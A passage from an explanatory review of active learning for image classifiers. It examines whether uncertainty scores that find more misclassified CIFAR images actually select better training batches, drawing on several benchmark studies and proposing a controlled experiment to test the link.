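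With the full distributions, choosing faces by true risk also beat random selection for all fourteen methods. For a network with mild dropout, the average error was 6.33 years with random selection, 6.18 with true risk, 6.15 with true regret and 6.13 with the network's own uncertainty. Choosing the faces people disagreed on most was worse than random selection for every method, and gave that network an average error of 6.81 years. Images with large errors can therefore be good choices to label, but ambiguous images are poor ones, at least where a fixed network already supplies good features.

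### When error-rich examples make a classifier worse

A misclassified image can also be a poor example to learn from even when its label is correct, it is typical and no other image in the batch resembles it. Țifrea, Clarysse and Yang (2023) proved this in *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* for linear classifiers with many more input features than labels. The following simplified example uses the same kind of data.

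Each example is a list of 1,000 numbers. The sign of the first number determines the class, and that number has a standard deviation of 3. The other 999 are random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A simple classifier adds the labelled examples of the positive class, subtracts those of the negative class, and takes the dot product of the total with a new example.

With 100 random examples, the first number is on average 2.4 away from zero, so the total is about 240 in the informative position. The noise in the other 999 positions adds up to a length of about √(100 × 999) = 316. This classifier is wrong on about 13% of new examples. It is wrong on about 47% of the 100 examples closest to the true boundary in a pool of 2,000, because their first number is only about 0.1 away from zero and the prediction depends mostly on the noise.

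These 100 examples score well on selection error rate, with a lift of 3.6. But they add only about 10 to the informative position, and as much noise as any other 100 examples. Adding them to the training set raises the error from 13% to about 17%, while adding 100 random examples lowers it to about 10%.

Țifrea and colleagues studied logistic regression, which is less crude than adding points together, but the same explanation applies to their theorem. The theorem holds when the input dimensions greatly outnumber the labels, few of the labels come from random selection, and many pool examples lie near the boundary. The labels contain no noise, and using the true boundary to select examples makes the result worse, because it finds the least informative ones more reliably.

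Țifrea and colleagues also tested logistic regression on 15 real tabular datasets, each with more than 100 columns. They first removed the examples that a linear classifier got wrong, to imitate noiseless labels. On most of the datasets, margin sampling was more likely than not to do worse than random selection over a broad range of label counts. Removing the 25% or 50% of the pool nearest the boundary improved margin sampling considerably.

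A deep network builds its own features instead of classifying raw pixels with a linear rule, so the theorem may not apply to it even when each image has more pixel values than there are labels. For example, a CIFAR image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a first round of active learning may have 1,000 labels. Țifrea and colleagues leave open whether their explanation carries over to deep networks.

### Oracles that know how much a label helps

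An oracle for active learning should be based on the effect of each label, not on whether the current prediction is wrong. Two studies have built such oracles by training on candidates with their true labels and measuring the result.

Bakker, van Hoof and Welling (2023), in *Learning Objective-Specific Active Learning Strategies with Attentive Neural Processes*, did this for every example in the pool, which is feasible only with classifiers that train quickly. On waveform, a small two-class dataset, they started with 100 labels and added ten, one at a time. Logistic regression reached 93% accuracy with the oracle's choices, compared with about 87% for standard methods. Very useful labels therefore exist, but some of the gain is artificial because the oracle chose labels by their effect on the test data.

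Koshorek, Stanovsky and colleagues (2019), in *On the Limits of Learning to Actively Learn Semantic Representations*, found much smaller gains with a neural network trained to mark who did what to whom in a sentence. In each round, they drew five random candidates, trained on each one with its true label, and kept the one that gave the best score on held-out sentences. This oracle scored at most 9% higher than random selection, at 200 examples, and less than 5% higher later. Choosing the longest sentence worked about as well as the oracle.

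To find out why, Koshorek and colleagues compared the five candidates again with a different random seed for training. They then averaged one divided by the rank of the first run's winner in the second run. This average is 1 if the winner always wins again and about 0.46 if the order is random. It was 1 for a linear model that recognises names in text, and for that model the oracle improved on random selection by at least 9.5%. For the neural networks, the average was much closer to 0.46. The label that looked best had often just had a lucky training run.

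The expected error reduction from a single label is therefore a sound definition of its usefulness, but it is hard to measure in a neural network, even with every true label available. The oracle of Koshorek and colleagues also chose greedily from only five candidates at a time, so it doesn't set a true upper limit. Increasing the number of candidates to 10 or 20 didn't help.

### Rare classes and later rounds

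Mistakes may be a better guide to which images to label when some classes are rare in the pool but count equally in the test. Suppose five of ten classes each have a tenth as many images as each of the others. They make up 9% of the pool but half of a balanced test set. If the network misclassifies 60% of their images and 10% of the rest, they account for 37.5% of its mistakes. A batch of mistakes would then contain about four times as many images from the rare classes as a random batch. If the test set had the same imbalance as the pool, those images would matter much less.

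The MNIST results of Aljundi and colleagues fit this pattern, since the extra mistakes their method found clearly improved accuracy only when half the classes were rare. Bakker and colleagues also report that their oracle gained more when classes were imbalanced. Neither result shows that the mistakes themselves were useful, because selecting images from rare classes directly could bring the same benefit. In Bakker and colleagues' tests on four image collections, including CIFAR-10, existing active-learning methods generally did worse on imbalanced data than on balanced.

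Selecting mistakes may also matter more once the network is fairly accurate. In the CIFAR-10 runs by Paplhám and colleagues, a network with 2,000 random labels was 59% accurate, so a random batch of 1,000 images would contain about 410 mistakes. With 10,000 labels it was 86% accurate, so a random batch would contain only about 140, and most of the new labels would go to images the network already classifies correctly.

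Their DCIC results fit this explanation. With single labels, selection by true regret had lower average accuracy than random selection on six of seven collections, but higher accuracy after the last round on five. It finished at 89.9% on Plankton, against 87.5% for random selection, and at 85.5% on Turkey, against 82.9%. With the full distributions, it finished ahead on four of seven. Margin sampling also overtook random selection in the experiments by Țifrea and colleagues once there were enough labels.

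As a network improves, however, ambiguous and mislabelled images make up a growing share of its remaining mistakes, which is a reason not to select those mistakes. The DCIC comparison of final accuracies is only indirect evidence that a batch of mistakes becomes the better choice in later rounds, because it covers selection by regret, not by risk.

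## Do scores that find more mistakes train better models?

If a network improves mainly by learning from its mistakes, the methods that rank mistakes best should also produce the best learning curves. *probly* tests the same twenty uncertainty methods on both tasks on CIFAR-10, so the two rankings of the methods can be compared.

### The same methods on both tasks

To test error detection, the researchers trained a ResNet-18 on 45,000 images with each method and rejected the test predictions with the highest uncertainty. The AURC is one minus the accuracy of the remaining predictions, averaged over all rejection rates.

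The researchers tested active learning by averaging test accuracy over five runs of nine rounds, from 1,000 to 10,000 labels. They also ran each method's networks with random and margin selection, which helps separate the effect of good predictions from that of good selection.

| Method | AURC (lower is better) | Average accuracy in active learning |
|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble of ten networks | 0.003 | 84.3% |
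| DUQ, a single network | 0.008 | 82.4% |
| Label smoothing, margin selection | 0.021 | 81.9% |
| Ordinary network, margin selection | 0.007 | 81.5% |
| Credal relative likelihood, another ensemble of ten | 0.004 | 81.1% |
| Temperature scaling, margin selection | 0.006 | 80.0% |
| Ordinary network, random selection | 0.007 | 79.4% |

Across the twenty methods, which exclude the ordinary network and its calibrated versions, the rank correlation between low AURC and high accuracy in active learning is about 0.55. This gives only limited support for judging scores by the mistakes they find, because three ensembles built in nearly the same way take the top three places on both lists. Without them, the correlation falls to about 0.27, which is too small to distinguish from zero with seventeen methods. AURC also improves when a network makes fewer mistakes, so a better predictor does well on both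 measures even if it is no better at choosing images.

Some methods do well at either finding mistakes or active learning, but not both. Label smoothing trains the network to put 91% probability on the recorded class and 1% on each of the others. Its AURC is three times that of the ordinary network (lower is better), yet it did at least as well in active learning. Temperature scaling had a slightly better AURC than the ordinary network but ended up barely ahead of random selection in active learning. This may be because it needs held-out images to choose the temperature, which leaves fewer for training.

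The deep ensemble leads the ordinary network using margin selection by 2.8 points. With random selection, the ensembles matched that network, so averaging ten networks adds about 2.1 points whatever the selection rule, leaving about 0.7 points for better selection. The ensembles also take around five hours to train on CIFAR-10, compared with half an hour for a single network.

Margin was the strongest selection rule overall. Total uncertainty, which includes ambiguity in the labels, did at least as well as epistemic uncertainty for most methods. On CIFAR-10 the two usually differed by less than half a point. The gap was much larger on a synthetic five-class tabular dataset, where Monte Carlo dropout averaged 82.2% with total uncertainty and 65.5% with epistemic uncertainty. Random selection with an ordinary network beat both, at 87.5%.

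This result gives some support to judging scores by the mistakes they find, because total uncertainty better predicts where a network is wrong, while epistemic uncertainty should in theory better predict what it can still learn. The researchers suggest that aleatoric uncertainty, which total uncertainty includes and epistemic uncertainty does not, is high near class boundaries and that labels there are useful. They also point out that a selection rule can only be as good as the estimate it uses, so the problem may be the epistemic estimates rather than the theory.

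For ImageNet, the same study measured error detection but not active learning. An ordinary ResNet-50 had an AURC of 0.073, and only six of 23 other methods did better. The best, a deep ensemble, reached 0.065. Most of the elaborate methods were therefore no better than an ordinary network at detecting mistakes, just as most were no better at active learning on CIFAR-10 than an ordinary network using margin.

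### How much selection gains over random on CIFAR

Uncertainty usually beats random selection on CIFAR-10, but the size of the gain depends heavily on the study:

| Study | Labels | Runs | Score | Lead over random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gashi and colleagues | After the first few of 20 rounds | 5 | Entropy | About 3 points |
| *probly* | Average from 1,000 to 10,000 | 5 | Margin | 2.1 points |
| *Soft Strategy Selection for Batch-Mode Active Learning* | About 5,000 | 50 | Margin | 0.3 points |
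| | | | Least confidence | 0.2 points |
| | | | Entropy | 0.1 points |

The third study trained for 50 epochs and the other two for 200, which may explain part of the difference, though none of them tested this. The third study's best method, ProbCover, does not use the classifier's predictions. It chooses images so that as much of the pool as possible lies close to a labelled image, and it reached 71.2% accuracy, compared with 69.4% for random selection and 69.7% for margin. So in that study, covering the pool mattered more than how many mistakes a score was likely to find.

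On CIFAR-100 the gains are smaller and come later. In Gashi and colleagues' experiments, entropy clearly beat random selection only after the 12th of 20 rounds, and BALD usually did no better than random.

Part of the gain in older studies may come from poorly trained baselines. *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation* (Lüth, Bungert and colleagues, 2023) tuned the learning rate, the weight decay (a penalty on large weights) and the data augmentation once, on the starting labels. Random selection then reached higher accuracy on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than three recent active-learning papers had reported for their own methods.

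They then compared random selection with four other selection rules on five image collections, each with three sizes of starting set. On CIFAR-10, these sets had 50, 250 and 1,000 labels. Only BADGE, which combines uncertainty with variety, never did worse than random selection. Entropy and BALD, which measure only uncertainty, both did worse in some settings.

### Gaps between scores and variation between runs

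In *Randomness is the Root of All Evil* (2023), Ji, Kaestner and colleagues compared seven selection methods and random selection under tightly controlled conditions. They started a ResNet-18 with 1,000 labels and added 2,000 in each round. After each round, they compared every pair of methods with a paired t-test on three runs and counted how often one was significantly more accurate. They required 90% confidence, so a method would beat an equally good one by chance in about 5% of rounds.

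On CIFAR-10, least confidence, entropy, BALD and BADGE each beat random selection significantly in 75% of the rounds. The differences among them were much less stable. The table shows how often the other methods significantly beat each one, averaged over all the methods, when the researchers ran the same experiment on two models of graphics processor:

| Method | NVIDIA A100 | NVIDIA RTX 3090 |
|---|---|---|
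| Least confidence | 1% | 2% |
| Entropy | 4% | 7% |
| BADGE | 8% | 26% |
| BALD | 10% | 12% |
| Core-set | 53% | 53% |
| Random | 67% | 84% |

Changing only the processor moved BADGE from ahead of BALD to well behind it. Changing the random starting set or the network's starting weights also reordered the closest methods, but random selection was last every time. On CIFAR-100, BALD came first and the margins over random selection were smaller. Random selection significantly beat least confidence and entropy in 17% of the rounds.

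Telling close scores apart takes many runs. In *Soft Strategy Selection*, each average comes from 50 runs and has a standard error of about 0.1 points. If the runs vary independently, a single run typically lands about 0.1 × √50 ≈ 0.7 points from the average, more than twice margin's lead over random selection. Each method would need more than forty runs for that lead to be twice its standard error, and most studies use three or five. By contrast, margin's 2.1-point lead in *probly* is about six times the combined spread of the two averages.

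Results also vary for reasons unrelated to the selection rule. According to a 2021 survey cited in *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring* (2026), the reported performance of random selection differs by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings. Comparing one paper's method with another paper's random baseline can therefore create or hide a gain of several points.

Results also depend on the software. Gashi and colleagues define their "variation ratio" as one minus the largest probability, the formula for least confidence. In their tests on CIFAR-10, it usually finished 2.5 to 3 points behind entropy, while Ji and colleagues found that least confidence was at least as good as entropy. The two scores rank most CIFAR-10 images almost identically once a network is well trained, so a gap of that size probably reflects how each team computed the score.

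Gonsior, Rieß and colleagues (2025), in *Survey of Active Learning Hyperparameters*, found the same problem on a much larger scale. They ran 4.6 million combinations of dataset, selection method, batch size, model and random starting point, using 92 datasets that did not include CIFAR. They also compared the results of the same method as implemented in different software packages. Two versions of QUIRE had a correlation of only 0.445. Even two versions of random selection reached only 0.785, which indicates how much of the variation is chance.

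They also ranked the methods on random subsets of these combinations and compared each ranking with the one from all of them. With fewer than about 2,000 combinations, the ranking could differ greatly between subsets, and it became stable only at about 4,000 or more. A study with one network, two datasets and five runs has far fewer, so it can show that uncertainty beats random selection by 2 points in its own setting, but it can't establish which of several similar scores trains the best networks.

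### Why a batch with more mistakes may not help

Near-copies, like the 500 ostriches, add mistakes to a batch but little information. Ji and colleagues' results with different batch sizes on CIFAR-10 fit this explanation. With batches of 1,000, BALD tied for first, and other methods significantly beat it in 3% of comparisons. That share rose to 10% with batches of 2,000 and 21% with batches of 4,000. For entropy, it stayed at or below 4% at all three sizes, so large batches do not harm every score.

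Lüth and colleagues saw a similar effect on CIFAR-100 with a pretrained network. BALD did worse than random selection with larger batches and about as well with smaller ones, while batch size made little difference to the other rules. But smaller batches are not always better. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Gashi and colleagues, selecting by entropy gave 3.5 to 4 points lower accuracy with batches of 500 than with batches of 1,000 when the labelled set had 2,000 or 3,000 images. Redundancy can't explain this, since smaller batches should contain fewer near-copies. The researchers suggest that very small batches contain too many hard images.

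A common remedy is to score only a random part of the pool. Ji and colleagues found that this clearly helped least confidence and entropy on CIFAR-100 but hurt them on CIFAR-10. Scoring only part of the pool usually lowers the share of mistakes in a batch, so the batches that trained better networks on CIFAR-100 probably had fewer mistakes.

Mistakes are spread unevenly across classes, so a batch of mistakes has a different class mix from the pool. An error oracle drawing randomly from the mistakes of Gogulapati's network would pick 23% cats and 4% automobiles, although each class makes up 10% of the images. The network might then improve on cats and learn less about the other classes. These shares show how large the skew can be, but they don't measure its effect on accuracy.

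A skewed batch can also help. Lüth and colleagues found that active learning generally gained more over random selection on datasets where some classes are rare. One was a version of CIFAR-10 whose most common class has fifty times as many training images as its rarest, while the test set has equal numbers of each. Uncertain images probably include many from the rare classes, which random selection hardly ever picks. But entropy still did worse than random selection on a dataset of traffic-camera images with very uneven class sizes.

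With very few labels, a network makes so many mistakes that finding more of them is easy and gives little indication of which images would improve training. The tuned networks of Lüth and colleagues reached about 44% accuracy with 200 labels. If a network is 44% accurate on the pool, about 56% of a random batch will be mistakes, so even an error oracle could have a lift of at most about 1.8.

Uncertainty scores also did worst at this stage in the CIFAR-100 experiments by Gashi and colleagues. In the second round, core-set selection, which spreads the batch over the pool, was 1.5 points ahead of random selection and almost 3 points ahead of entropy, which put entropy more than a point behind random. By the 20th round, entropy was almost 2 points ahead of core-set. A score may therefore find plenty of mistakes in every round but improve the network only in the later ones.

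Better training can remove much of this early disadvantage. After Lüth and colleagues tuned their training, entropy failed when the initial labeled set was small, but the other rules held up even with networks trained from random weights. They conclude that active learning can begin earlier than previous studies suggested.

**Pretraining and augmentation.** A change to the training procedure can improve a network more than any selection rule. With better settings, the networks of Lüth and colleagues reached 44% accuracy with 200 labels, while those in an earlier study needed 1,000. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which training on randomly altered copies of the images raised BADGE's accuracy by 10 points towards the end of active learning.

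Networks can also learn from the unlabelled pool, either by pretraining on it or by using its images during training. In the experiments by Lüth and colleagues, both approaches reduced active learning's gain over random selection, probably because the network had already learned much of what the selected labels would have added.

In two of their CIFAR-100 results, the networks were about 50% accurate, but BALD helped only one of them. It did worse than random selection for a pretrained network with 2,000 labels, and it helped a network without pretraining that had 5,000 labels. Both networks misclassified about half of the images, so the number of mistakes in the pool did not determine whether selecting by uncertainty would work. The batch sizes also differed, at 500 or 1,000 for the pretrained network and 5,000 for the other, which makes BALD's success with the second network even more surprising.

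The network that selects the images is rarely the one that people end up using. In most experiments, researchers retrain from new random weights after each round, and a team may later use its labelled images to train a larger model. The later network might have correctly classified some of the images that the first one got wrong, even without their labels.

In *Soft Strategy Selection*, ProbCover and core-set both chose images using the internal representation of a separate network, which had been pretrained without labels and stayed the same throughout. This network had no information about the mistakes of the ResNet-18 that the researchers then trained from random weights on each selection. ProbCover's images gave the highest accuracy of all the individual methods, 71.2%, and core-set's gave the lowest, 58.7%. Selections made without information about the model's mistakes could therefore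 be much better or much worse than random.

Scores cannot target a trained network's mistakes in the first batch, because no network has been trained yet. *A Mechanism-Driven Theory of Phase Transitions in Active Learning* (2026) follows the usual practice of drawing the first batch at random for every method that needs a trained network. In *Are Candidate Models Really Needed for Active Learning?*, Mohan, Manjunath and colleagues (2026) instead use a network with random weights to select the first images, for example those on which it is least confident. They report results comparable to those of methods that start with a trained network.

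With ten equally common classes, an untrained network would get about 90% of the images wrong by chance, so even a batch made up entirely of mistakes would have a lift of only about 1.11. Its first selections must therefore have been adequate for some reason other than an ability to find mistakes. The later rounds used trained networks, so this result applies only to the start of active learning.

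### An experiment that would test the link directly

The mechanisms above can all operate at once, and most published comparisons change the predictor along with the score. A direct test would hold the predictor fixed and measure both the mistakes in each batch and the accuracy gained from it:

1. Draw a random labelled set from the CIFAR-10 training images and train one ResNet-18 on it with dropout, saving copies during training.
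2. From this one network, compute several scores for the rest of the pool: least confidence, margin, entropy, BALD, label dispersion and late disagreement. Each selects a batch of 1,000 images. Add a random batch and a batch from the error oracle, which makes eight.
3. Count how many images in each batch the network misclassified, and compute the lift.
4. For each batch, add its labels to the original labelled set and train new networks from scratch, with the same settings and the same set of random seeds.
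5. Subtract the average accuracy after the random batch from the average accuracy after each of the others. This is the batch's gain.
6. Rank the eight batches by lift and by gain, and compute the rank correlation.
7. Repeat with other starting sets and with more labels, for example 1,000, 2,500, 5,000 and 10,000.

Every score starts from the same labelled set in each repetition. This makes the lifts comparable, but it also means the experiment measures the value of one batch rather than a sequence of batches.

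The experiment uses three starting sets at each of four sizes, eight batches per starting set, and five new networks per batch, so it needs 12 × 8 × 5 = 480 training runs. *probly* reports a training time of half an hour for one CIFAR-10 network. At that rate, the runs would take at most 240 hours on a single graphics processor, about a sixth of the 1,500 hours used for the whole benchmark. They would finish sooner because these networks train on so few images.

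A single rank correlation over eight batches is very imprecise. Even if lift and gain were unrelated, it would typically land about 0.38 above or below zero, so only the average over the twelve starting points would be informative. Reporting the correlation without the random batch and the error oracle would also help, because these two have by far the lowest and highest lift and could dominate the result, as the ensembles dominate the correlation in *probly*.

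Even a high correlation would not show that the mistakes cause the gain, because a batch with more mistakes also differs in its class mix and in how typical its images are. Since the labels are known, an experimenter can build batches that differ mainly in the number of mistakes. For example, one could draw batches with 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% mistakes, each with 100 images of every class, choosing at random among the mistakes and among the correct predictions. If accuracy rises steadily with the share of mistakes, the mistakes probably cause the gain. If accuracy stays flat, the scores that beat random selection must do so because of something else about the images they select.

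*Soft Strategy Selection* measures gains with less computation by avoiding retraining. Its method, FractAL, fills each batch with images from several selection rules and uses influence functions to estimate how much each rule's images lowered the loss on a validation set. Influence functions approximate how a network's weights would shift if some training images counted slightly more.

The researchers checked this estimate by removing each rule's latest images, retraining the network, and comparing validation performance with and without them. In the five rounds they report, the rankings from the estimate and from retraining had an average correlation between 0.70 and 0.80. They agreed on the best rule 70% to 80% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. But the check covered only ProbCover, core-set and random selection, which differ far more in accuracy than the uncertainty scores do, so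 it is doubtful that the estimate could separate least confidence from entropy.

Several studies cover parts of the proposed experiment. Chen and colleagues recorded lift and accuracy together, but on text. Aljundi and colleagues counted mistakes and measured accuracy in separate runs. Paplhám and colleagues compared methods on both tasks on CIFAR-10, but did not hold the predictor fixed. These studies do not add up to the full experiment on CIFAR, though someone may have run it.
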